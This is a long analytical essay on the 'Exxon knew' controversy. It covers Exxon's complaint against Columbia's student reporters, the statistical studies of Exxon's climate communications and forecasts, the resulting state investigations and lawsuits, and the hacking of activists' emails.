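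Cohen presented the matter as research misconduct. Quartz's *A Columbia University dean says ExxonMobil's ethics allegations against the school are false* quotes him citing a university policy against manipulating research materials or omitting data. The Columbia Journalism Review called it a stretch to equate journalism with academic research. Jeffers, the Exxon spokesman, told the magazine that he had looked for an exemption for the journalism school and found none. Coll thought journalism's own standards should apply.

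Exxon could have sued for libel instead, but it would probably have had to prove that the journalists wilfully disregarded the truth. A lawsuit would also have let the newspaper's lawyers demand Exxon's files.

Cohen's main charge was that the reporters had "cherry-picked—and distorted" employees' statements to suggest that company researchers had reached definitive conclusions about climate risk decades ago (McCauley, *Exxon Targets Journalists Who Exposed Massive Climate Change Cover-Up*). His chief example was Levine's 1989 presentation to the board, which he said the reporters had deliberately misread as an effort to mislead the public. Coll replied that Levine had opened with a warning about uncertainty but then listed many things Exxon's scientists could estimate reliably, including future carbon dioxide levels. In Coll's view, Exxon was disputing the articles' emphasis and had not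 found a factual error.

Exxon had a better case here than Coll allowed, because Levine's doubts about the size of the warming went well beyond the opening paragraph. But Levine also warned the board that demands for immediate action could lead to "irreversible and costly Draconian steps", which is a political worry rather than a scientific one. He advised the company to "extend the science". The New York Review of Books article takes this to mean convincing policymakers and the public that they should wait for more research. Levine could also have meant only that scientists should do more research, and a lawyer taking his deposition could have asked him which he meant.

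Exxon's communications staff privately admitted that they did not dispute much of what Inside Climate News had reported, according to the outlet's article *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn't Dispute The Findings*. Coll's view of the complaint about Columbia was similar.

Cohen also complained that Rust had given Exxon only a day to respond to one of the articles. Coll answered with a long record of emails between Rust and the company's press officers. Rust had sent specific questions a month before publication. Exxon's staff said they would answer, but two weeks later, after Rust had followed up, they sent only a broad statement about the company's climate research that did not answer her questions. Coll wrote that Cohen or his colleagues had these emails and could see that the charge was false. ICN also sent Exxon more than two dozen questions a week before its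 first article. The company replied in general terms and later declined to answer any questions.

Another complaint was that Rust had told Exxon her project would differ considerably from ICN's. The Arctic article did differ, but the second article covered much of the same ground as ICN's series. Exxon therefore had some reason to feel misled, although Rust may not have known how similar her work would be to ICN's.

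Cohen also implied that the two teams had colluded, which Coll called "entirely an invention on your part". The teams did share a funder, and the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted a spokesman for Energy In Depth, a project backed by the oil and gas industry, who said this raised questions about their objectivity. A shared funder is a good reason to ask whether the reporters worked together, but it is not evidence that they did.

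Cohen's most personal charge was that Sara Jerving, one of the reporters on the Arctic article, had presented herself to interviewees as an Arctic researcher and not as a journalist. Coll read her emails requesting interviews and found that she had consistently identified herself as a journalist.

Near the end of the letter, Cohen mentioned Exxon's "numerous and productive relationships" with Columbia, including research programmes and the hiring of graduates, and asked to discuss "the possible remedies available to us". Exxon's foundation had given the university about $219,000 in matching gifts the year before. McCauley reported on the news site Common Dreams that the company was threatening to pull its funding. Cohen had not written that, but many readers took it that way. In HuffPost's *Exxon Mobil Screwed Up Its Attack On Columbia For Climate Reports*, the crisis-management consultant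 Jonathan Bernstein said it was too easy to read the passage as an implied threat, whatever Exxon had intended. ICN noticed that Cohen had not mentioned Columbia's partnership with Exxon in the tanker project.

Coll told Folkenflik in *ExxonMobil, Columbia University Clash Over Student Journalists' Reports* that Exxon had crossed the line from advocacy into "a kind of harassment". Exxon told Quartz that it stood by its letter. The project continued despite the complaint, and on 31 December the Los Angeles Times published a third article, by Amy Lieberman and Rust, on how oil companies had prepared for warming while fighting regulation.

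### Who paid for the Columbia project

Exxon's strongest objection concerned the project's funding. Cohen said that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, one of the project's backers, had a "bias against the oil and gas industry" and that the newspaper had not told its readers about the funding. According to HuffPost, Coll replied that the Rockefeller money was clearly disclosed.

The Columbia Journalism Review found that neither article named the funders when it appeared in October. The project's website did not list them until 6 November, and the Los Angeles Times added the names to the online articles only after Exxon's complaint became public. The magazine concluded that the project had botched the disclosure. This finding carries some weight because the magazine is published at Columbia's own journalism school and disclosed that it received money from another Rockefeller group.

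Rust explained that the project had no website until 9 October "because we were operating in stealth mode". She blamed bureaucracy for the further delay, and said that anyone who had asked about the funding during the reporting had got a full answer. Jeffers replied that more people had likely read the articles in their first month than in the few days since the newspaper added the names, and he was probably right.

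Coll's stronger argument was that the funders had no influence on the work. The project had six outside backers, and the newspaper decided what to print. Exxon also paid for research at Columbia, and nobody assumed that it dictated the results. Nobody seems to have produced evidence that a funder interfered.

The Rockefeller Family Fund's leaders wrote in The New York Review of Books that they and others had paid for reporters to find out what Exxon and other American oil companies "had really known about climate science". They hoped the answer would build support for strong climate policies. Richard Tofel, president of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his organisation accepted money for beats but not for specific stories. The Family Fund's description sounds closer to a story than a beat, although the fellowship covered energy and the environment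 more generally.

The reporting's funding matters more for the interviews than for the 1989 presentation, which anyone can read and judge for themselves. Readers cannot see what a reporter left out of an interview, so they have to trust the reporter's judgement, and they might reasonably want to know who funded the work.

### What the sources said afterwards

House Oversight Committee Democrats later published emails that show the other side of two of Jerving's interviews. On 14 October 2015, five days after the Arctic article appeared, Croasdale, the Imperial ice researcher quoted in it, wrote about it to Peter Noble, a consultant on Arctic and offshore engineering. He was annoyed because Jerving had told him that she was researching the history of Arctic operations in Canada, but a note on the article said that she belonged to a group comparing Exxon's public statements with its internal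 planning. Croasdale conceded that everything she had quoted was in the public record, but complained that "she did not disclose her true purpose". He wrote that he might have refused to see her or set conditions if he had known.

The next day Croasdale heard from Dan Masterson, another veteran of Arctic work, who had met Jerving that March. Masterson copied out his diary entry about the meeting, in which he had described her as a postgraduate journalism student at Columbia, very pleasant and very bright. They had talked for about an hour and a half about his career and Arctic operations since the 1970s, and climate change had not come up. If Jerving had asked about it and persisted, he wrote, "I would have terminated the interview."

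Coll and Croasdale can both be right. Jerving could have truthfully told people that she was a journalist and described her subject as Arctic history without mentioning what she hoped to learn. Masterson's diary shows that he, at least, knew she was a journalist. Rust's remark about "stealth mode" also fits Croasdale's complaint, since a source who looked for the project's website before October would have found nothing.

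Cohen's accusation looks like a distorted version of Croasdale's. Croasdale told Noble that he was in "damage control mode with ExxonMobil", so he was apparently in touch with the company. He had complained that Jerving did not explain her purpose, but Cohen, writing to Columbia five weeks later, accused her of hiding that she was a journalist. Maloney and Khanna, who led the congressional inquiry, concluded from internal company documents in *Investigation of Fossil Fuel Industry Disinformation* (2022) that Exxon's allegations against Jerving and Rust were false. They are right about the charge that Jerving hid her profession, but they leave out Croasdale's milder complaint.

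Journalists generally owe the people they interview an honest account of who they are, but not a summary of the article they plan to write. In March 2015 Jerving may not have known what the article would be. But both men wrote that they might not have cooperated if they had known where the interviews were leading. Sources who feel tricked can also warn their former colleagues. Noble had already declined to join a Columbia panel on the Arctic because he suspected it had an agenda, and after reading the article he was glad he had declined.

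### Interviews compared with depositions

A witness in a deposition knows who is suing whom and over what, usually has a lawyer present, and cannot end the session just because the questions turn to global warming. Unlike Jerving, a lawyer could have made Masterson discuss the subject, but Masterson would have arrived prepared and would probably have said much less about Arctic work in the 1970s.

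The reporters had an advantage over lawyers in finding people to interview. Lawyers can question people who are not parties to a case, but they first have to know that those people exist and matter, and the federal rules normally limit each side to ten depositions. ICN could follow a name on a memo to a retired chemist, and from there to another name, without explaining to a judge why either was relevant. Imperial's Arctic researchers had worked in Calgary, and while an American court cannot simply order a witness living in Canada to testify, Jerving only needed the researchers to agree to meet her.

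The reporters also had an advantage in timing, because they could start calling people before anyone had sued, let alone survived a motion to dismiss. Exxon's former employees were old enough that, with a few years' delay, some could have died before anyone interviewed them.

Depositions would have helped most with the people who had the least reason to talk to a reporter. None of the surviving members of Exxon's 1989 board commented to the Los Angeles Times, but a lawyer with a subpoena could have asked them what they thought Levine was recommending and whether they agreed to it.

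## Statistical studies of the published documents

Exxon's main objection to the 2015 articles, which it raised in its letter to Columbia, was that they relied on cherry-picking. The company put some of its internal papers online and told the public to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, of Harvard University's history of science department, accepted the challenge in 2016, as they explain in the opinion article *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change* (Harvard University).

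Researchers can test a charge of cherry-picking by counting across all the released papers. If the reporters chose unrepresentative quotations, the papers they didn't quote should look different. But the count covers only released papers, so any selection in what was released also affects the result.

### Counting positions in 187 documents

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 36 "advertorials" (paid, editorial-style columns on the opinion page of The New York Times) with 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 47 other publications, such as conference papers, speeches and pamphlets. Exxon strongly influenced the sample, because it had posted 22 of the 32 internal documents itself and 101 of the publications came from its own list of its scientists' work. The advertorials came from a collection by PolluterWatch,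 a campaigning website.

The two researchers read the main parts of each document and marked passages that acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by people. They then classified each document's overall position as acknowledgement, doubt, both, or neither. Implicit acknowledgements counted. For example, they included a 1995 paper on making the oceans more alkaline so that they would store more carbon, because it rested on the assumption that carbon dioxide was worth storing. One researcher coded every document. To check the coding, both separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents, and they agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases.

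They also excused doubts that were reasonable at the time. In documents dated 1990 or earlier, they excused doubts about whether the earth was warming, and in documents dated 1995 or earlier, doubts about whether people were the cause. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, first reached each conclusion.

| Kind of document | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Other positions |
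|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 5 mixed, 2 reasonable doubt, 1 doubt |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 mixed, 6 doubt |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 3 reasonable doubt, 1 other |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 2 mixed, 21 doubt (81%) |

If a document's type were unrelated to the position it took, a gap as large as the one between the peer-reviewed papers and the advertorials would arise about four times in ten trillion. Chance therefore can't explain the gap, but the way the documents were selected might, because they aren't a random sample.

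The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on excusing the early doubts. Without that allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming without also expressing doubt, while 11 did both and 4 expressed only doubt. (The main text does not explain why the total falls from 20 to 18.) Still, 14 of the 18, or 78%, acknowledged it at least in part, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials, or 19%. Exxon's staff usually gave both the finding and the doubts about it in private, while the advertorials mostly gave only the doubts.

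Supran and Oreskes also coded whether each document treated warming as serious, but the evidence on this point is weaker. Of the 21 advertorials that took a position, 13 expressed only doubt, while 14 of 17 internal documents acknowledged possible harm at least in part. Supran and Oreskes call the variation across the four kinds of document significant, but its p-value is 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only ten of the peer-reviewed papers discussed the effects of warming.

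The advertorials also differed sharply from the internal documents on whether the problem could be solved at a reasonable cost. Of the 36 advertorials, 23 expressed doubt, compared with 3 of the 32 internal documents. This question is partly a matter of economic opinion, so the difference is weaker evidence that the company contradicted its scientists. Another 24 documents, none of them advertorials, mentioned the risk that limits on emissions would leave some fossil fuel reserves unusable.

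### The advertisements the first study missed

Exxon first replied that a few sentences in two advertorials undercut the findings. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Oreskes and Supran (2017) pointed out that their sample already included both advertorials, and accused the company itself of cherry-picking.

Vijay Swarup, an Exxon vice-president, made a more serious reply in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), objecting that the researchers had looked at less than 3% of the company's advertorials in the newspaper. Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that most advertorials were about other subjects and that no more than 4% took any position on climate change. They had studied all the relevant advertorials they had.

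Supran and Oreskes had nonetheless missed some advertorials. For an addendum published the same year, they searched a newspaper database and reviewed 1,448 advertisements. For 1989 to 2004, the period of the original sample, the number of advertorials that took a position on human-caused warming rose from 26 to 39, and the share expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%. They described their original finding as reinforced. The larger sample does make it more reliable, but judging by the change in the totals, only about 7 of the 13 additional advertorials expressed doubt. The PolluterWatch collection had apparently overrepresented advertorials that did. Swarup was right that the sample was incomplete, but adding the 13 advertorials did not remove the gap.

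Over all years the share was lower still, at 31 of 61 (51%), mainly because the company's advertorials began to acknowledge the problem in 2005. They nearly always did so by discussing ways to cut emissions, without saying that people were warming the planet.

### Exxon's scientists and Mobil's advertisements

Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999. Mobil placed the advertorials of the 1990s, while nearly all the internal documents came from Exxon. Much of the 2017 study therefore compared what Exxon's scientists had written with what Mobil, a competitor, had published. Swarup argued that the study had obscured this and that its conclusion was invalid.

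This was Exxon's best point. Supran and Oreskes replied that their citations attributed every advertorial to the right company, and that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. But their headline percentages combined the two companies, and a company can inherit responsibility for a statement without having known it was wrong.

The addendum offers a better answer because it includes advertorials from 2000 to 2004, after the merger, when the company buying the advertisements also employed the scientists. Of the 16 that took a position, 12 expressed doubt. Sixteen is a small number, but the contrast with the internal documents and the scientific papers is still far too large to be explained by chance.

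Some evidence also shows what Mobil itself knew. A 1983 Mobil status report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by about 1.7 to 3.3°C, but noted considerable scientific uncertainty. Ten years later, a Mobil budget proposal recommended continuing to give $25,000 a year to a Columbia University laboratory for work on the oceans' role in climate. The proposal listed getting to know leading experts as one benefit for Mobil's scientists. So Mobil had access to mainstream science when it ran its advertisements. But the evidence comes from a handful of papers, and nobody has statistically compared Mobil's private and public statements.

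The advertorials are nearly useless as evidence about Exxon before the merger. A case that Exxon contradicted its own scientists in the 1990s has to rely on its other public statements, such as Lee Raymond's speeches.

### The coders and the readers

Exxon also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the 2017 study, and filed her critique in a Texas court in March 2018. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* lists seven objections, including that the study pooled Exxon and Mobil and that Supran and Oreskes let context from outside the documents guide their coding.

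Her most damaging objection was that the investigators did the coding themselves, with a graduate student helping to check it. Ideally, coders do not know what a study is meant to test. The investigators also had strong views. In 2015 Oreskes had asked on Twitter whether Exxon deliberately misled the public, and answered, "Hello. Of course they did!"

Supran and Oreskes replied that Neuendorf was an expert for hire and had never published her critique in a peer-reviewed journal. They complained that Swarup, who cited the critique, said only that Neuendorf had written it at Exxon's request. Her paper disclosed the payment, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. The payment is a reason to check her arguments, but it does not answer them.

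Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind every coding so that anyone can check them, and they say Exxon has not disputed any of them. They would have had to misjudge about 18 of the original 26 advertorials for the advertorials to match the internal documents. That is hard to believe of texts like a 1997 Mobil advertorial that read, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

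*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) later compared the wording of 180 of the company's texts by computer and found that ExxonMobil had overemphasised some terms and topics in public and avoided others. Using a computer reduces the worry about biased readers, but comparing wording cannot determine whether a text accepts or doubts the science. The obvious remedy would be for outsiders to recode the documents without knowing the study's purpose. In 2020 eight student assistants helped sort the advertisements for relevance, but Supran and Oreskes again coded the positions themselves. Neuendorf's criticism of the method therefore stands, although it probably makes little difference to the result.

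She also objected, correctly, that counting statements cannot show their effect on readers. Supran and Oreskes concluded that Exxon "misled the public", but they had no data on what the public believed. They cited an experiment in which an ExxonMobil advertorial affected how important readers thought an issue was, which is different from changing their minds about the science. Their counts support calling the advertorials misleading but cannot show how many people were misled.

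Statistical studies also cannot establish intent, because counting documents doesn't show whether the person who approved an advertisement had read the research or sincerely disagreed with it. Individual cases sometimes provide better evidence. In 2000 the company ran an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called its use "very misleading" because one patch of ocean doesn't represent the planet. But the people who chose the graph may not have understood it.

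### How accurate Exxon's forecasts were

Several of the documents contained graphs of future temperatures, which the 2017 study had not tested. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Oreskes and Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in Potsdam, compared these graphs with the temperatures later observed.

The three searched the internal documents and peer-reviewed papers for projections of both temperature and the carbon dioxide or other influences behind it. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five publications from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic co-authors. The other four, including the IPCC's 2001 projection, came from outside sources.

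The researchers digitized the printed curves and aligned them with the average of five temperature records. For each projection, they fitted a straight line from the year of publication to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner, and expressed its slope as warming per decade. They did the same for the observed temperatures. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

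They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of someone who had predicted no change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of predicting no change)

A perfect projection scores 100%. One that does no better than predicting no change scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

The graph in Glaser's 1982 primer scored 82%, so its error was about 18% of the error of predicting no change. If the world had warmed by a round 0.2°C a decade, it would have been 0.74°C warmer by 2019, 37 years later. A prediction of no change would have been wrong by that amount, and the Exxon planners' projection would have been wrong by about 0.13°C. The projection still narrowly failed the consistency test, because the planners had drawn it without error bars, which left little room for error.

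The graph did worse on a second measure, which allows for emissions rising differently than the forecaster assumed. This measure divides the warming by the extra heating effect of the gases, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide, that effect is 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new concentration to the old. On the 1982 graph, 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide gives 1.3°C more warming than 450. The heating effect of that increase is 5.35 × ln(600/450), or about 1.54, while the effect of a doubling is 3.7. The graph therefore implies 1.3 × 3.7 ÷ 1.54, or about 3.1°C of warming per doubling, the top of the range given in the primer.

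That was too much. The projection scored only 37% on this measure, which suggests that the real response was nearer 1.9°C. The planners' dates were nearly right partly because two errors offset each other. They overestimated the effect of a given amount of gas and apparently underestimated how fast the total heating effect would grow.

The 16 projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for the 18 academic and government projections in an earlier assessment. The average skill scores were also close, at 67% for Exxon's set and 69% for the others. The models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves averaged 72%.

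Supran and colleagues reported that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. Both figures come from testing whether the projections were consistent with the observed warming. Ten of the 16 projections passed, which is 63%. Some graphs contained separate projections for high, middle and low emissions, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 of 12, or 83%. Twelve of the 16 passed on the measure that allows for emissions. "Accurate" is a strong word for passing this test, because a projection with wide error bars passes more easily than a precise one.

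The private forecasts were somewhat worse than the published ones. The eight projections in internal memos scored about 60% on average, and the eight in publications scored about 74%. The graph that Black showed executives in 1977 scored minus 22% because it predicted far too much warming.

Exxon's agreement with outside scientists is better evidence of what the company knew than the later accuracy of its forecasts, because its staff could see that agreement at the time. In 1984 Shaw, the senior Exxon scientist, presented a table comparing the company's expected warming of 1.3 to 3.1°C with the 1.5 to 4.5°C expected by leading research institutions. A correct forecast doesn't necessarily show that the company knew it was right. Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could check the graph against the temperatures of 2019, and a manager could reasonably have wondered whether to trust it.

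### Who paid for the studies

The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Supran's work on the 2023 study, and Harvard paid for Oreskes's. The fund had also helped pay for the 2017 study and for the Columbia reporting that the studies were partly meant to test. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) accuses its critics' funders of releasing "flawed academic reports".

Oreskes had also been a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has filed complaints against Exxon, although the authors state that the firm had no part in the research. These interests are good reasons to check the work, which is fairly easy for the 2023 study because the authors posted their digitised data and code.

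### Whether Exxon's scientists were themselves unsure

Robert Bradley, founder of the free-market think tank Institute for Energy Research, argues that Exxon's scientists were themselves unsure. If so, the company had no settled private knowledge to contradict. The 2017 study partly supports this view, because most of the internal documents counted as mixed before the researchers excused early doubts.

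Supran and colleagues reply that the uncertainty in Exxon's projections was about 21% either way, close to the 16% for independent scientists, and that the projections ruled out zero human-caused warming. The first part of this reply is weak because the 21% measures how precisely one can estimate the average of the 16 projections, which has little to do with how sure any scientist felt. Shaw's table is more useful because it shows that Exxon's range was wide and that everyone else's was too.

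The second part is stronger. Exxon's scientists were unsure how much the earth would warm and when the warming could be detected, but they did not conclude that more carbon dioxide would have no effect. In eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, ten of them internal, the median estimate of when human-caused warming would become detectable was 2000. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

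Bradley's argument therefore works fairly well for the 1980s but badly for the late 1990s. Haroon Kheshgi, Exxon's principal climate scientist, contributed to the chapter of the 1995 IPCC report that found a "discernible human influence on global climate". In a 2004 advertorial, the company still stated that scientific uncertainties limited anyone's ability to determine the human role. But Kheshgi co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers in the sample, so he and his co-authors produced most of the company's scientific record in the later years.

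### Whether the knowledge was already public

Exxon cited a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists as evidence that it had hidden nothing. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it. They say they never accused Exxon of hiding its research, and that Exxon falsely claimed they had withdrawn such an accusation.

The 2023 results strengthen this defence. Half of the 16 projections appeared in publications, and the most accurate, which scored 99%, came from a report that the US Department of Energy published in 1985. If Exxon's forecasts were about as good as everyone else's, a diligent reader of the scientific literature could have known roughly what Exxon knew. The internal documents contained very little about the climate that was not available elsewhere, though they revealed a good deal about the company.

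Supran and Oreskes reply that few people could have been such readers. The typical peer-reviewed paper in their sample had 21 citations, from which they infer an audience of tens to hundreds. They needed the libraries of two universities and loans from abroad to collect the papers. The New York Times advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, could reach millions of people. This is a fair point about ordinary newspaper readers, but it is less convincing about governments and journalists, who could read the IPCC's reports.

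So the defence rebuts the claim that Exxon kept the world ignorant of global warming. But it also makes the advertisements harder to explain, since the company could hardly claim not to know about research its own scientists had published.

Like the reporters, the researchers had few internal papers from the 1990s. All but two of the internal documents date from before the 1990 IPCC report, while nine of the advertorials that expressed doubt appeared in 1997 alone. For those later years, the studies had to compare the company's public statements mainly with its scientists' published papers.

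## How the published documents led to subpoenas and lawsuits

ICN began its series in mid-September 2015, and the second Los Angeles Times article came out on 23 October. In November Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, subpoenaed Exxon under state laws against deceptive business practices and securities fraud. Maura Healey, the attorney general of Massachusetts, sent the company a civil investigative demand in April 2016.

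### What prompted the investigations

Courthouse News reported that both investigations began after the 2015 articles. The timing alone is weak evidence that the articles prompted them, since the officials might have been planning to act anyway. The wording of the officials' demands is better evidence, and federal judge Valerie Caproni summarised it in a later ruling, *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Healey* (Caproni, 2018).

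Schneiderman asked for records since 1977 of Exxon's research and internal deliberations on climate change, its advertising, and its support for outside organisations. Black briefed Exxon's management committee in 1977, but few people outside the company knew this until ICN reported it. Healey demanded all documents and communications concerning a 1982 technical review of the greenhouse effect, apparently the one that Glaser sent to colleagues with his primer.

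One published document can lead investigators to many unpublished ones. The primer recorded what Exxon's planners thought but not how anyone replied. An investigator who knows it exists can demand the replies.

Healey also gave her own reason at a press conference on 29 March 2016, saying, "We can all see today the troubling disconnect between what Exxon knew" and what the company had told investors and the public. She had not yet sent her demand, so she was probably talking about what reporters had published.

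Some efforts were under way before the articles appeared. New York had been investigating the coal company Peabody Energy, which agreed to restate its financial disclosures to clarify what its own models showed about the cost of emissions rules. Schneiderman said he was pursuing a similar theory against Exxon. Campaigners had also wanted such a case for years. By Exxon's account, which Caproni had to assume was true at that stage of the lawsuit, a group of them met in La Jolla, California, in June 2012 and discussed litigation as a way to get the company's internal documents. Exxon also alleged that some of them met staff from attorneys general's offices in June 2015, three months before ICN's first article.

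New York might therefore have investigated an oil company's disclosures without the reporting. But the historical part of both investigations, which went back nearly forty years, almost certainly came from the articles. New York soon moved away from it. In autumn 2016 Schneiderman's office asked for documents on "stranded assets", oil and gas reserves that new climate rules might make too expensive to extract. Exxon later told the court that New York was no longer investigating what the company had historically known. The case New York took to trial and lost in 2019 was about how Exxon had accounted for the future cost of climate rules.

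### From published memo to complaint

Most plaintiffs, unlike an attorney general, must get past a motion to dismiss before they see any of a company's files. To get past it, their complaint needs enough specific facts to make the accusation plausible. Courts generally require more detail for fraud claims, including who made the false statement and when.

A company's advertisements and speeches are public, but before discovery a plaintiff usually lacks evidence that the company knew its claims were wrong. The 2015 reporting provided some of that evidence about Exxon.

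Massachusetts Attorney General Healey sued Exxon on 24 October 2019, and her office amended the complaint in June 2020. According to the office's *Attorney General's Office Lawsuit Against ExxonMobil*, the state accuses Exxon of misleading investors about the risks climate change posed to its business and deceiving consumers about how much its products contribute to it.

Anderson, Exxon's lawyer, accused Massachusetts of misquoting seven documents, all of which were on public websites. The state could therefore have written the historical allegations that relied on them without getting any documents from Exxon.

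To show that Exxon misled investors, the state needs the company's recent statements to them and evidence of how it was estimating the risks at the time. A memo from 1982 can't show that Exxon misled people who bought its shares decades later. The published documents are more useful for the accusations that it misled consumers, because they help show that the company had long understood what burning its products does.

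In June 2021 a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the case, which opened the way to discovery.

The published documents probably mattered more to Boulder, Colorado. The city and county sued Exxon and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018. Unlike a state attorney general, they could not subpoena the companies before suing, so they presumably had to build their account of what the companies knew from what was already public. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Justice Elena Kagan remarked that the complaint "talks a lot about misrepresentations".

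### Exxon's lawsuits against its investigators

Exxon sued Healey in a federal court in Texas on 15 June 2016, about two months after her demand arrived. The next day Exxon asked a Massachusetts state court to set the demand aside, and suggested that it wait for the federal court. Exxon later added Schneiderman to the federal case, which moved to New York and came before Caproni.

Exxon argued that the two attorneys general were violating its constitutional rights by punishing it for its views on climate policy. It cited their March 2016 press conference with former vice-president Al Gore and several meetings between campaigners and state lawyers. Judge Caproni dismissed the case on 29 March 2018. She wrote that Exxon was relying on "extremely thin allegations and speculative inferences", and she refused to let it file a longer complaint because the extra details would not have helped. Inside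 Climate News' *Judge Rejects Exxon's Attempt to Shut Down Climate Fraud Investigations* suggests she also thought Exxon had cherry-picked from the transcript of the press conference, which is what Exxon had accused the journalists of doing with its documents.

Exxon suspected that the officials had an improper motive, but it had no internal document from either office to prove it, so its case could not get past the pleading stage to discovery. Someone who sued Exxon in 2014 for knowingly misleading the public would have had much the same problem.

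Exxon appealed three weeks later. By then it had also lost in Massachusetts's highest court, on 13 April 2018. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Office of the Attorney General*, the judges held that Exxon was subject to the state's jurisdiction, and rejected its arguments that the demand was too broad and that Healey had issued it "solely as a pretext". The US Supreme Court declined Exxon's request to take the case.

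Although Exxon lost, it gained time, because two years passed between Healey's demand and the ruling that upheld it. Exxon did better against Claude Walker, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, who had also subpoenaed it. Exxon sued him in Texas, and the suit ended after Walker withdrew the subpoena. The Virgin Islands may have been less able than New York to afford a long fight with an oil company.

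In 2018 Exxon also tried to compel testimony from Matthew Pawa, a lawyer whose strategy was behind much of the litigation against it, and from other lawyers. Texas allows a company to ask for depositions before suing anyone, much as an attorney general can issue a subpoena before suing. A Texas appeals court blocked the depositions in 2020 because the state's courts had no jurisdiction over the people Exxon wanted to question.

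More recently, Exxon has sued critics over what they said about its plastics recycling. Borst (2026) reported in *Judge rejects Exxon's defamation case against enviros* that a federal judge had thrown out the company's claims against environmental groups but let it pursue similar ones against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. This suggests that an official who publicly accuses Exxon should expect to be sued, although the dispute is unrelated to the 2015 documents.

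### The stolen emails

In January 2016 a group of campaigners and lawyers met at the Rockefeller Family Fund's office in New York to discuss how to hold Exxon accountable. One of them was Kert Davies, founder of the Climate Investigations Center. Beaumont (2026) reports in *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked* that about a month later Davies began to get odd emails that looked like notices from social media sites. The first read "Kert, you have 5 poke". Davies clicked some of the links, and in early March he asked other campaigners whether they had received anything similar.

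Hackers were sending campaigners messages designed to trick them into giving up their passwords. Reuters' *ExxonMobil Consultant Under Investigation for Hack-and-Leak of Environmentalist Emails* (November 2024) drew on data showing that the hackers targeted more than 500 email addresses of environmentalists and their funders, colleagues and relatives between 2015 and 2018.

In April 2016 the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Free Beacon published stories within 24 hours of each other about a memo listing topics for the January meeting. One topic was how to persuade people that "Exxon is a corrupt institution". Reuters reported that the FBI believed the memo had come from the hacking.

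One person, the Israeli private investigator Aviram Azari, has gone to prison. He pleaded guilty to running hacking campaigns against people around the world, and in November 2023 a New York judge sentenced him to 80 months. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York stated in *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison* that one campaign targeted climate activists and that leaks of the stolen documents led to articles about the New York and Massachusetts investigations of Exxon. Prosecutors added in a sentencing memo that Exxon had used such articles in its defence. They did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

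Nobody has yet proved who paid for the hacking. Prosecutors say that another Israeli investigator, Amit Forlit, hired Azari for a Washington lobbying firm. According to a US prosecutor's affidavit, described in *Private eye accused of hacking American climate activists loses UK extradition fight* (Copley and Newlove, 2025), the firm picked out people it wanted to discredit on behalf of a Texas oil company, and Forlit or an associate passed lists of these targets to Azari, who hired the hackers. The prosecutor also alleged that the firm then shared private documents, or versions of them, with the oil company, and that they soon appeared in articles the company later cited in court.

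The affidavit was meant to keep the firm's name secret, but in one place the prosecutor wrote "DCI Group", which lobbied for Exxon for years. Forlit's own lawyer also named DCI and ExxonMobil in a court filing while arguing that the prosecution was political. Reuters went further than the prosecutors and determined that DCI had leaked the memo to the media. It also reported that DCI had shared the stolen material with Exxon first. That claim is the most damaging to Exxon, and it comes from one anonymous source familiar with the investigation.

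Exxon told Reuters that it "has not been involved in or aware of any hacking activities" and called claims to the contrary conspiracy theories. DCI has called the allegations about its role false and unsubstantiated.

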